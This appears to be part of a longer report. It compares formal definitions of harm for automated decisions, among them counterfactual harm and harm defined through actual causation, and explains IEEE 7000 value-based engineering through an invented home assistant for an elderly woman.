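According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. The drug therefore did not harm the resident in pain. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula that a machine can use in its decisions. It has these ingredients:

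- *a* is the action the system took, and *ā* is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- *x* is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action cannot change, such as the patient's age.
- *y* is the outcome that followed. *Y(ā)* is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and *y′* stands for each value it could have taken.
- *U* is utility, a number for how good the result is for the person affected.
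- *M* is a causal model, a set of equations for how the outcome depends on the action, the context and hidden factors such as an allergy.
- *P* is probability, and Σ means a sum over all values of *y′*.

The harm done is then:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

For each outcome the default action could have produced, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. The "max" turns negative amounts into zero, so cases where the action helped cannot cancel cases where it hurt. Benefit, b, is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To predict harm before acting, the system averages h over the possible outcomes, which gives the expected harm E[h].

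Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose that it should maximise this instead:

E[U | a, x] − λ E[h | a, x; M]

The weight λ (lambda) is the system's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the system maximises expected utility as before. At λ = 1 it accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least two extra units of benefit.

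The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, so a system that compares only recovery rates cannot choose between them.

Let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 had no effect on the patients who die after it, so they would have died anyway and the harm to them is zero. Patients who die after treatment 2 were allergic to it. In the model, the allergy is independent of how well people withstand the disease, so each of these patients had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, and the harm to each is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Out of 100 patients, treatment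 1 benefits 30 and harms none, while treatment 2 benefits 40 and harms 10. Under the new objective, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues also applied the objective to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Slightly lowering the dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

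"Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug. This excludes side effects, so a doctor would need a measure of utility that includes them before using the result. The optimum moved by only about a tenth at a weight of 100, which suggests that the expected harm was already small.

An ordinary objective with an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would penalize the wrong treatment if a new formulation made treatment 1 the one with the deadly reaction. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this under mild conditions. For any objective that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a policy that is optimal by that objective does needless harm. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

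### When someone else would have done it anyway

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone's goal is to save the refugees, but it bombs their camp by mistake. Without the bomb, the rebels would have killed them, so they are no worse off and, under the counterfactual comparative account, the drone has not harmed them. Few people would accept that conclusion. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can.

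Beckers and colleagues therefore build on a theory of actual causation that Halpern helped to develop. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the action. This theory applies that test while holding some other facts as they actually were. The rebels never actually attacked. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

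The definition of harm then has two conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default utility, a level she could reasonably expect. Taking the action instead of some alternative must also have caused this outcome instead of a better one. Beckers and colleagues call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to an even worse outcome.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict on the drone by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. They would count the bomb's direct effect on the refugees and leave out its effect on the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who chooses the paths can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that this freedom is necessary, and offer two cases with the same equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander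 shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They expect most people to say that the thief harmed Bob but that the bystander did not harm the captive. Beckers and colleagues could get both verdicts by setting a lower default utility for the captive, but the analyst would have to choose that default.

A definition of harm based on actual causation can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But the second sharpshooter never fired, and if the analyst holds that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. By the definition, the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him.

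### When a system fails to help

Another problem with the simple comparison is that it can count a failure to help as harm. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the simple comparison Batman harmed him.

Both formal accounts avoid this with a default. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action, and an action never does harm compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues take having no clubs as the default utility, so Robin is not below it. Either default could change with the circumstances. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, he could reasonably expect them. Likewise, a waiter who gets no tip has a stronger claim to have been harmed in the United States than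 in much of Europe.

Suppose the robot rolls past a fallen resident without alerting anyone. It harmed her if the home bought it partly to watch for falls, but only failed to benefit her if the home bought it just to deliver medicine. No formula can decide which default applies, because that depends on what the home has promised its residents. The home should therefore write the default into the requirement, for instance that the robot must call a nurse within 30 seconds of detecting a person on the floor.

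### What the baseline changes

The harm attributed to each of the two treatments depends heavily on the baseline. The table gives the share of patients who would die under each option but would have lived under the baseline, calculated from Richens and colleagues' model.

| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
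| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment. Compared with treatment 2, it harms the 16% of patients whom it fails to cure but treatment 2 would have saved. If the baseline is whichever option would have been best for each patient, both treatments harm 16%, and the difference the example was meant to show disappears. Richens and colleagues raise this problem against a quantitative version of the rival definition, which uses that baseline. They grant that this baseline may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which patients are allergic.

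Beckers and colleagues object in turn to default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. If the guideline treatment is the default action, the formula yields no harm, though the doctor plainly harmed her. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do, so the analyst should compare with no treatment. That reply works, but the choice of baseline is open to abuse, because a manufacturer accused of harm will prefer one under which its product did no harm.

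The list of available actions also matters. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The designers allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse.

The manufacturer's model includes two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Under that model, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the alternative would have been worse. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that action, and Bob drives as well as he claims, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done and what he would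 have done with eight seconds' warning.

### One patient or the average?

Some statisticians reject comparisons within a single patient. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist harm". A treatment does interventionist harm if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. By this test, treatment 2 is harmless compared with no treatment, since it raises survival from 50% to 80%.

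Their main worry is that nobody can observe counterfactual harm, because no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival among untreated patients and 80% among treated patients, and those figures are consistent with any share of harmed patients from 0% to 20%. Richens and colleagues can tell the treatments apart only because they stipulate how each one works. Engineers using their formula would need similar knowledge of mechanisms, or would have to accept a range of possible values for the harm.

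Sarvet and Stensrud also warn that if the outcome is death, policies designed to limit counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. Suppose treatment 2 improves slightly, curing 82% and killing 18%. Its expected harm is 0.09, and at λ = 1 its score is 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73. The system still picks treatment 1, which scores 0.80, so two more patients in every hundred die than under treatment 2. Defenders of such policies can reply that the disease killed those two, and that a doctor has a stronger duty not to kill than to save. A later section considers whether a designer should build that duty into a machine, and at what weight, alongside other rules for trading harm against benefit.

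Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl defended the counterfactual approach with an example in which, they argued, only counterfactual analysis would detect a harmful treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud responded in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl had used non-experimental data in only one of the two analyses. They report a proof that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment harms. This weakens the claim that detecting harm from data requires counterfactuals, but it doesn't apply when someone already knows that a treatment kills people with an allergy.

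The latest objection is that minimising counterfactual harm can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent trials of three options for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies (1) and the rest still have latent tuberculosis (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
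- With weak antibiotics, five in six develop a less resistant form (3) and one in six recovers without side effects (6).

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a change would benefit at least as many patients as it harms could end up where she started.

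Sawant and Stensrud say the circle arises because counting patients ignores how much each one gains or loses. Their criticism applies less widely than their title suggests, because Richens and colleagues' formula does measure how much. If the default stays fixed, that formula gives each treatment a single score, so no circle can arise. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which is always consistent once someone has assigned utilities to the outcomes. But they show that strong antibiotics can rank best or worst depending on which of two reasonable-looking sets of utilities is used.

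Other researchers have applied the counterfactual measure where the baseline is fairly natural. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), a system that advises human experts does harm when an expert who would have been right unaided gets the answer wrong with its help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar measure to show that outsiders can roughly infer from an AI system's behaviour how much harm it believes its decisions cause.

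### Where both accounts strain

Harms that many parties cause together are difficult for a test that examines one action at a time. Suppose a river loses its fish if 900 or more care homes flush old medicines into it, and 1,000 do. If any one home stopped, the fish would still die, so by this test no home does any harm. Actual causation does better because it allows a group of actions to be a cause. Any 101 homes together caused the loss, since without them only 899 would have flushed their medicines. Each home is then part of a cause, but the theory does not determine each home's share of the harm. A regulator would do better to limit what each home may discharge.

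A different question is how to add up harms to many people. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious method, multiplying each person's harm by its probability and summing the results, is not always appropriate. If the robot's alarm wakes 200 residents for a minute, their total harm could exceed that of one resident's broken hip, depending on the number someone has chosen for a minute of lost sleep.

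It is unclear whose utility the formula should use for an ecosystem. A marsh has no preferences, and on Feinberg's account it is hard to see how it could have a stake in anything. A modeller can still define utility as something like the number of species in the marsh, but the formula then measures a condition that somebody values, not how well off anyone is. The baseline is also harder to choose than for a patient. If a factory has polluted the marsh for 50 years, a new filter may look like a benefit compared with last year but like continuing harm compared with the time before the factory.

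Loss of options is hard to capture under both accounts because they define harm by outcomes. Suppose the robot locks the garden door at night, and one resident has never gone out after dark and never will. Her health, mood and company are the same as they would have been with the door open, so under either account she is not harmed unless the modeller has assigned utility to the open door itself. Feinberg's list covers this case more easily because it includes a welfare interest in some freedom from interference, which she has regardless of what she wants. To protect that interest, the home needs a requirement about the door itself, for example that residents can open it from the inside at any hour. A tester can check this without asking who would have used the door.

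## How does value-based engineering turn a value at risk into a requirement?

Value-based engineering (VBE) is a procedure for noticing early what matters to the people a system affects and turning it into requirements. For example, a tester can easily check that residents can open a garden door from the inside, but someone must first notice that the door matters to them. The core of VBE is IEEE 7000, which ISO/IEC/IEEE outline as five processes. Engineers explore how and where the system will operate, collect and rank the values it affects, define requirements that serve those values, and design the system to limit threats to the values. Throughout, they keep a record that stakeholders can inspect. A company can combine these processes with any development method, including agile ones.

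A specialist called the Value Lead guides the work and runs the discussions. This person knows enough moral philosophy to interpret the discussions and understands the technology well enough to talk to its developers. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers and engineers share that responsibility. The organisation has to provide time and money, involve a wide group of stakeholders and have the support of its top managers. Spiekermann and Winkler present these conditions as necessary, while ISO/IEC/IEEE say only that meeting them makes the standard easier to apply.

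In this invented example of the process, a company plans to sell a home assistant for older people who live alone. The device has a loudspeaker, a microphone, a pill dispenser and an electronic lock. It hands out medicine, orders shopping, handles telephone calls and opens the front door. The people the company consults include Ilse, who is 83 and lives on the third floor of a block of flats. Her daughter lives two hours away and would pay for the device.

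### The system, its setting and its stakeholders

The team starts with a concept of operations, a rough outline of what the system will do, who will use it and where its data will go. For the home assistant, the outline would show that the microphone sends Ilse's voice to a cloud service and that the lock reports to its manufacturer whenever the door opens. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) ask companies to take responsibility for such partners too, because customers experience everything as one product. If the lock manufacturer's server fails, Ilse may be stuck on the landing even though the company's own software is working. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend testing whether the company can access the parts of a partner's system it relies on. Customers have little influence over standard cloud services, so the company may have to look for an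 unusually open supplier.

Next the team studies the setting, in person if possible. Spiekermann and Winkler show why with the example of a household robot that always tells the truth. The family it serves is hiding a political dissident, and when an oppressive regime's police come to the door, the robot tells them where he is. The same rule would have done no harm in most homes. A visit to Ilse would reveal less dramatic facts that also matter, such as the old packets of tablets she keeps in a kitchen drawer and the neighbour with her spare key who looks in most days. The team should also consider what might happen if the assistant were widely used. For example, the corner shop might lose half its customers to deliveries.

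This step is difficult for products without a particular setting. ISO/IEC/IEEE consider the standard suitable for a care robot in a nursing home or a chat system that gives medical advice, but less suitable for a generic camera system or computer chip. The language model inside Ilse's assistant is more like the chip, since its developer could not know that it would control her front door. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend analysing the setting no later than when someone trains a generic technology for a known industry or applies it there. Following that advice would leave much of the work to the assistant's maker, who may have little power to change the model.

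The stakeholders include people who use the system directly, such as Ilse, her daughter and a visiting nurse. They also include people who are only affected by it, such as the neighbour, the shopkeeper and any guest whose voice the microphone picks up. For a telemedicine service, Spiekermann and Winkler named 20 kinds of stakeholder, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam and young doctors whose reputation was still too weak to earn a good rating. Spiekermann and Winkler also want critics of the system to take part, and everyone to be free to question what others claim. Ilse may not want to contradict her daughter, who is paying, so the team should probably interview the two separately.

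### Three questions about values

The team then puts three questions to the stakeholders, each of which comes from a moral theory.

Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so the utilitarian question is what good and bad effects the system would have on everyone if many people used it. Ilse says she would stop worrying about whether she had taken her tablets. The nurse fears that Ilse might take a dose from the dispenser and another from the kitchen drawer. The neighbour expects to see less of Ilse.

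Virtue ethics is about character, so its question is how years of use would change the people affected. A friend suspects Ilse would lose the habit of keeping track of things herself. The daughter admits she would be tempted to check the door log every evening.

Duty ethics asks people to act on principles they could want everyone to follow. The team therefore asks which of the values at stake are important enough for society to protect. Ilse answers that an adult decides who comes into her home.

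Spiekermann and Winkler changed the wording of this question between 2020 and 2022. In 2020 they asked what each stakeholder would want to see protected as a universal law. In 2022 they asked which principles the members of the project team wish to preserve in society, although they still wanted a broad group to discuss all three questions. The change could matter if, for example, the engineers are 30 and the customers are 80, because the two groups may want to preserve different principles.

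All three theories belong to the Western tradition, so the 2020 version requires another question based on an ethical tradition from the region where people will use the system. Asking it in a place where people expect children to look after their ageing parents might show that a machine that hands out medicine would embarrass a son in front of his relatives.

The questions borrow from moral theories without applying them in full. A utilitarian would add up the effects and pick the design with the best total, whereas a VBE team only collects them. The questions are useful because each draws attention to something different. Spiekermann and Winkler think many practitioners of value sensitive design ask only about benefits and harms, and so follow a kind of utilitarianism without having chosen it. If asked only about benefits and harms, the daughter might not have mentioned the door log, because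 her curiosity has not harmed anyone yet.

### From answers to core values

People do not always name the values behind their concerns. In the telemedicine case, someone worried that patients would lie in a video call to get a quick sick note and called this a lack of accountability. The analysts recorded accountability and also honesty, which the speaker had described without naming.

The Value Lead sorts such answers into clusters. Each cluster has a core value, which is central to the system in its setting and which people usually want for its own sake. The cluster also contains value qualities, which are the concrete ways the system can realise or undermine the core value. IEEE 7000 calls these "value demonstrators". Ilse objects to the door log, her friend does not want the microphone to record visitors, and the nurse asks who can read the prescriptions. These concerns all belong to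 the core value of privacy.

A value disposition is a feature of the system that enables or inhibits a value, such as a switch that physically disconnects the microphone. Engineers can build the switch, but privacy itself depends on what happens when people use the device. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore describe systems as "bearing" values, not having them. This distinction also helps explain failures. If Ilse never uses the switch because she cannot reach it, the disposition is there but her privacy has not improved.

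A Value Lead can decide which values are core by counting how often each one comes up. Spiekermann and Winkler did this for the telemedicine service, but they warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones. They advise Value Leads to trust their own judgement and then ask the stakeholders whether the result is right. The stakeholders' confirmation is very important because two Value Leads could still sort the same answers differently.

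This vocabulary comes partly from Max Scheler, a German philosopher who wrote in the early twentieth century. In his view, values exist independently of preferences and conventions, and people become aware of them by feeling attracted or repelled. Privacy, on this view, keeps its value even if a chief executive considers it outdated. A team can use the terms without accepting the philosophy, but the philosophy helps to justify the next step, because if values exist independently of what people say about them, stakeholders can overlook part of a value.

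The Value Lead therefore completes each cluster from the law and the philosophical literature. Ilse and the others discussed privacy in terms of who can listen and who can read the records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right to obtain their data, correct it and take it to another provider. Correction matters if the assistant has stored the wrong allergy. On freedom, some philosophers would add that it matters whether the daughter could lock the door remotely, even if she never does.

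Managers and stakeholders then rank the clusters, using criteria discussed in a later section. At this point, Spiekermann and Winkler also require the company to consider not building the system.

### A list at the start or at the end

Nobody has yet shown Ilse a list of harms, because Spiekermann and Winkler want Value Leads to make sure that no existing list "primes" the organisation. Their evidence includes the Viennese exercise about a fashion shop's tracking system, in which students who had read a list cited privacy, while students who visited the shop cited helpfulness. Those who visited also learned what helpfulness would involve, such as quick access to sales staff, better orientation in the shop and less wasted time. A designer can work with these details, which a general list would not have included.

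They also point to the two voice assistants that answered a sad user, one with compassion and the other with toughness. Neither quality appears on the widely accepted lists of principles, although both could influence a child who grows up with the assistant. According to Spiekermann's history of the standard in Technology and Society, the working group also avoided lists because it built on value sensitive design, which made it seem clear that the standard should explore values from the bottom up. This explains the choice but is not evidence that exploring values this way leads to better systems.

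In the home-assistant example, a team that began with the six categories of harm might have asked Ilse whether she was afraid of falls, fraud or loneliness. She would have answered politely, but might never have mentioned that she likes choosing her own tomatoes and that the walk to the shop is her favorite part of the day. An assistant that reminds her of the shop's opening hours and reads out her shopping list might suit her better than one that has everything delivered.

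But this objection applies to starting with a list. A team can also use one after the stakeholders have spoken, when it can no longer influence what they say, to see which of the six categories are still empty. In Ilse's case, nobody interviewed in her kitchen was thinking about delivery vans, so the interviews covered every category except ecological harm.

VBE already includes checks of this kind. The Value Lead uses the law to complete the clusters, and managers compare their ranking with existing ethical guidelines. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard includes an annex of typical ethical values and another on legal, social and environmental feasibility. One criterion for ranking values is that the environment should be preserved as far as possible, but managers can't rank a value that nobody has identified. A check against the six categories before the ranking would therefore fit into the method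 without changing it much.

This check has limits. A Value Lead who knows the list well may steer the interviews towards it without meaning to. The team may also treat a category as finished once it has one entry. For example, after recording that alarms might frighten Ilse, they could tick off psychological harm and never ask whether she might come to depend on the assistant for company.

### Six requirements for the home assistant

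The team translates each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements (EVRs). An EVR is more concrete than a value quality but does not specify the technical solution. For informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of an EVR that requires the information to be "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". They recommend adding measurable thresholds where possible, which testers or certifiers can use later. Their example lacks a threshold and needs one, since lawyers and customers may disagree about what a layperson understands. A stricter version might require that nine out of ten customers can say afterwards who will receive their recordings.

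The table gives one EVR for each category of harm. The thresholds, like Ilse, are fictional. The last column shows how the company will put each EVR into practice.

| Harm | Core value and value quality | EVR | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Health: the right dose at the right time | The dispenser releases only doses on the current prescription. If a dose is still in the tray after 60 minutes, the assistant calls a contact chosen by Ilse. | Full impact assessment |
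| Psychological | Peace of mind: calm reminders | In a four-week trial with 100 users, at most five report that a reminder or alarm frightened them. | Standard risk-based design |
| Economic | Financial security: control over spending | When a caller tries to defraud Ilse, the assistant lets a payment through on the same day in fewer than one in 100 attempts. | Standard risk-based design |
| Social | Friendship: regular company | Staff phone every customer one month and six months after delivery. Within a week, they offer a visiting service to anyone who now sees fewer people. | Organisational measure |
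| Ecological | Care for nature: few delivery trips | The assistant combines non-urgent orders into at most two deliveries a week. | Standard risk-based design |
| Freedom | Self-determination: deciding who comes in | Except in an emergency, nobody can open the door from outside or read its log without Ilse's consent. She can withdraw consent at any time, with effect within one minute. | Full impact assessment |

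Some of these EVRs need further work. The team has to define "emergency", or Ilse and her daughter will each use their own definition. For the medicine, the team would also consult other standards, because ISO/IEC/IEEE leave the details of health, security and safety to those standards.

The method does not determine how strict a threshold should be. A company could write an EVR for every value, set easy thresholds and meet them all. Spiekermann and Winkler see this danger and advise companies to agree on minimum standards with their stakeholders. They cite the many European firms that obtain consent to data collection with long legal texts, or with forms that cover half the screen until the customer agrees. These firms can say they asked for consent, but few customers have understood what they agreed to.

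### Three routes from a requirement to a control

An EVR can lead to an organisational measure, to a standard risk-based design process, or to a full impact assessment.

Organisational measures need no new technology. In the fashion shop, a help button is pointless without enough staff to respond, so the shop has to hire more. In the telemedicine case, all five EVRs that Spiekermann and Winkler give as examples were organisational. For instance, the service's aim of equal access to specialists depended on finding doctors who would treat uninsured patients at an affordable price. The home assistant's requirement about companionship is also met through organisational measures. The firm has to employ people who make the calls and find a visiting service, and no change to the software could replace them.

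Most technical EVRs take the standard route. The team asks what could prevent the system from fulfilling the EVR. Each answer is a threat, and for each threat the team devises a control. For the economic EVR, the threats and controls might look like this:

| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| The caller speaks an order over the loudspeaker, and the assistant takes his voice for Ilse's. | The customer must press a button on the device to confirm any payment. |
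| The caller persuades Ilse to place the order and press the button herself. | The assistant holds gift cards and payments to new recipients until the next morning, and then asks her again. |
| The caller persuades Ilse to switch off the holding period. | Changes that weaken protection take effect only after 24 hours. |

To test the controls, staff play fraudsters in 300 calls with different scripts. A tester obeys every instruction, so the result depends on the device rather than on how trusting a customer is. The device passes if no payment goes through on the same day. A device with a true failure rate of one in 100 would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99^300), assuming the calls are independent and resemble real fraud.

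A device that blocked every payment would also pass the first test, so the team adds a second, in which at least 190 of 200 ordinary grocery orders from shops the customer already uses must go through at the first attempt. Neither test measures how much the controls delay other legitimate purchases. If Ilse wants to send her grandson a gift card on his birthday, she has to order it the day before.

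For this route, Spiekermann and Winkler also recommend that designers' personas (descriptions of imaginary typical users) include people who are affected by the system but do not use it, such as Ilse's neighbour. They also recommend combining the controls with the ordinary functional requirements in a single prototype. Otherwise one team might build the holding period while another builds a one-touch payment button that bypasses it.

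The full impact assessment is for cases in which failure could be especially serious. Spiekermann and Winkler advise companies to carry one out whenever a failure is reasonably likely to harm someone's life or health, even if no law requires it. The assessment also applies when an important law is at stake or a regulator requires one.

On this route, the team first determines the "protection demand" by asking what would happen to each stakeholder if the system did not fulfil the EVR. The team usually grades the answer on a simple scale. The demand is low for Ilse's vitamin tablets, so a reminder may be enough. It is high for her blood thinner, because too little could lead to a stroke and too much to severe bleeding. A locked compartment and a weekly check by the nurse would be more appropriate for that drug.

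The team also examines how likely each threat is. In 2020 Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledged that probabilities are hard to calculate for many human and social threats, and said it is enough to judge whether such a threat is realistic. This is sensible when there are no data, but it makes the ranking of threats rather coarse. Nobody knows how often people with a dispenser also take tablets from an old packet, but it could plainly happen to Ilse. The team therefore has to respond, perhaps by having the pharmacist collect her old packets when the device is installed.

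Finally, the team records the residual risk, which is what remains with all controls in place. Ilse's friend might still bring her painkillers that are unsafe to take with the blood thinner. This route can also be expensive. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that existing components may not be suitable if their makers developed them without such an analysis. If the lock's manufacturer cannot explain what happens in a power cut, the company may have to build its own lock.

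### The Value Register and life after release

The team records each chain from value to control in the Value Register. In the home-assistant example, financial security might be core value 3, control over spending might be value quality 3.1, and the requirement about fraudulent callers might be EVR 3.1.1, with its threats and controls listed underneath. A developer who wants to remove the holding period can first look up why it exists. An auditor can start from the company's stated values and check whether each one has led to a control in the product.

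According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the register also helps a company remember why it rejected certain measures and how much priority it gave value-based features compared with other features. This only works if someone keeps the register up to date after the release. For instance, a new version of the language model could change how the assistant reacts to a caller, so the team should repeat the fraud tests before installing it.

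The team monitors the system to check whether the controls work in real homes and to find values it missed or misunderstood, including those of people who never use the system. If monitoring reveals either kind of problem, the team can return to the EVR and look for new threats and controls.

Suppose that six months after the release, the company's helpline hears from several customers who lost money to the same trick. A fraudster rang on Monday, told them to order gift cards, and rang again on Tuesday morning to make sure they confirmed. The assistant fulfilled EVR 3.1.1 every time, because no payment went through on the same day. The error was in the requirement, which delayed fraudulent payments but didn't prevent them. With the register, the team can trace the problem to that line and rewrite it, for example by letting Ilse name a friend who must also approve any gift card over €50. She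 may find that humiliating, so the team would have to ask her first.

### Where the standard stands in 2026

IEEE 7000 became the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 through a fast-track procedure. *Value-Based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023), a textbook on the method, guides companies with case studies and forms.

The standard does not appear to be under revision. In April 2026 IEEE (2021) listed it as active and showed no current projects for the working group that wrote it. In August 2026 the British standards body BSI still listed the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering. Life cycle management* (2022), as current. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, so a review is due by 2031.

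In Austria, people can obtain a personal certificate in the method. Austrian Standards' *Zertifizierungsprogramm P90 Certified Value-based Engineering Ambassador (VBE-A)* (2024) describes an exam of 30 multiple-choice questions, half of them about a case study. Candidates have an hour, may consult their notes and the internet, and need 60% of the points to pass. According to Austrian Standards' *Value-based engineering ambassador*, applicants need at least 24 hours of training or a year of relevant experience, and the certificate is valid for three years. WU Vienna, Spiekermann's university, reports in *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* that 43 professionals obtained it in the first nine months.

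The certificate covers only what a person knows. If the maker of the home assistant employed ten certified ambassadors, Ilse would have some reason to think they understood the method, but no proof that they had used it well on her device. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that even full use of the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply it.

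Recent uses of VBE go beyond the design of new products. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies VBE to an existing career-advice chatbot, using conversations with it to identify the core values at stake and the system characteristics that undermine them. This is close to how a VBE team would monitor a product after release, and it suggests that the vocabulary can help diagnose a system that somebody else built. In industry, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut has applied the standard to an education technology project, which its head of requirements engineering discusses in IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*.

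*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a comparison of AI ethics frameworks, describes the IEEE 7000 series as highly "developer-centric" because it makes ethical deliberation part of design. The paper also warns that because nobody can enforce voluntary frameworks, they may do less about systemic risks than binding laws such as the EU AI Act. The maker of the home assistant could follow the whole standard, pick the convenient parts or ignore it. To find out which, a customer would have to ask to see the Value Register.

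## Does value-based engineering find harms that ordinary design misses?

The best evidence on what VBE adds comes from a study of 71 students. They named hundreds of harms when answering the method's moral questions, but none in their ordinary product plans. However, they were not asked about harm in the planning task, and nobody appears to have measured whether products designed with VBE hurt fewer people. A complete Value Register would be evidence that a company had followed the method, but not that its product was any safer.

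### A teddy bear, a courier app and a telemedicine platform

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the three questions with product roadmapping. A roadmap lists the features a company plans to add to a product over time, based on technical trends, competitors' products and customers' presumed needs. Roadmapping is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary planning, since 89% of product managers in an industry survey cited in the paper listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities.

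The participants were master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for couriers who deliver restaurant meals by bike, and 24 on a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a real telemedicine start-up, whose chief executive presented it to them. Everyone first drew up a roadmap. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they answered the questions about the same product.

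Coders then sorted more than 2,000 ideas and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. They counted an idea only the first time a participant had it, so if a student raised privacy in both tasks, it counted only for the roadmap.

| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Added by the moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.3 | 4.9 |

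In answering the questions, the students identified 541 adverse effects: 121 for the app, 243 for the bear and 177 for the telemedicine platform. Some were familiar, such as breaches of privacy, while others depended on the product, such as exhausted couriers or a child whose creativity suffers from constant play with a digital toy. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2022) gives further examples from the same students, including bike lanes crowded with couriers and families who rarely eat together because everyone orders in.

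Of the three questions, the utilitarian one came first and added the most ideas about values, 9.3 on average, compared with 5.9 for the question about character and 2.5 for the one about duty. The character question brought up 44 of the 47 virtues that the students named. Students often returned to privacy when answering the duty question. That question came last, after they had already named the obvious ideas, but it also produced the fewest ideas in a pilot that asked it second. A team short of time would lose least by shortening the duty discussion, though it did prompt some ideas about equality and freedom that the other two questions had missed.

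### Ten more harms, or ten times as many?

Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2022 that each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average, citing a 2021 working paper by Bednar and Spiekermann. The published averages for the three products do range from 16.1 to 19.4, but they came from students. No couriers, children or patients took part, and the telemedicine average is per team rather than per person.

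They also credited students with finding 54 unique value violations and 63 positive values for the telemedicine platform. Neither number appears in the 2023 article. The 54 may be the 177 adverse effects with repeats merged, which would fit the word "unique", but the article does not give that count.

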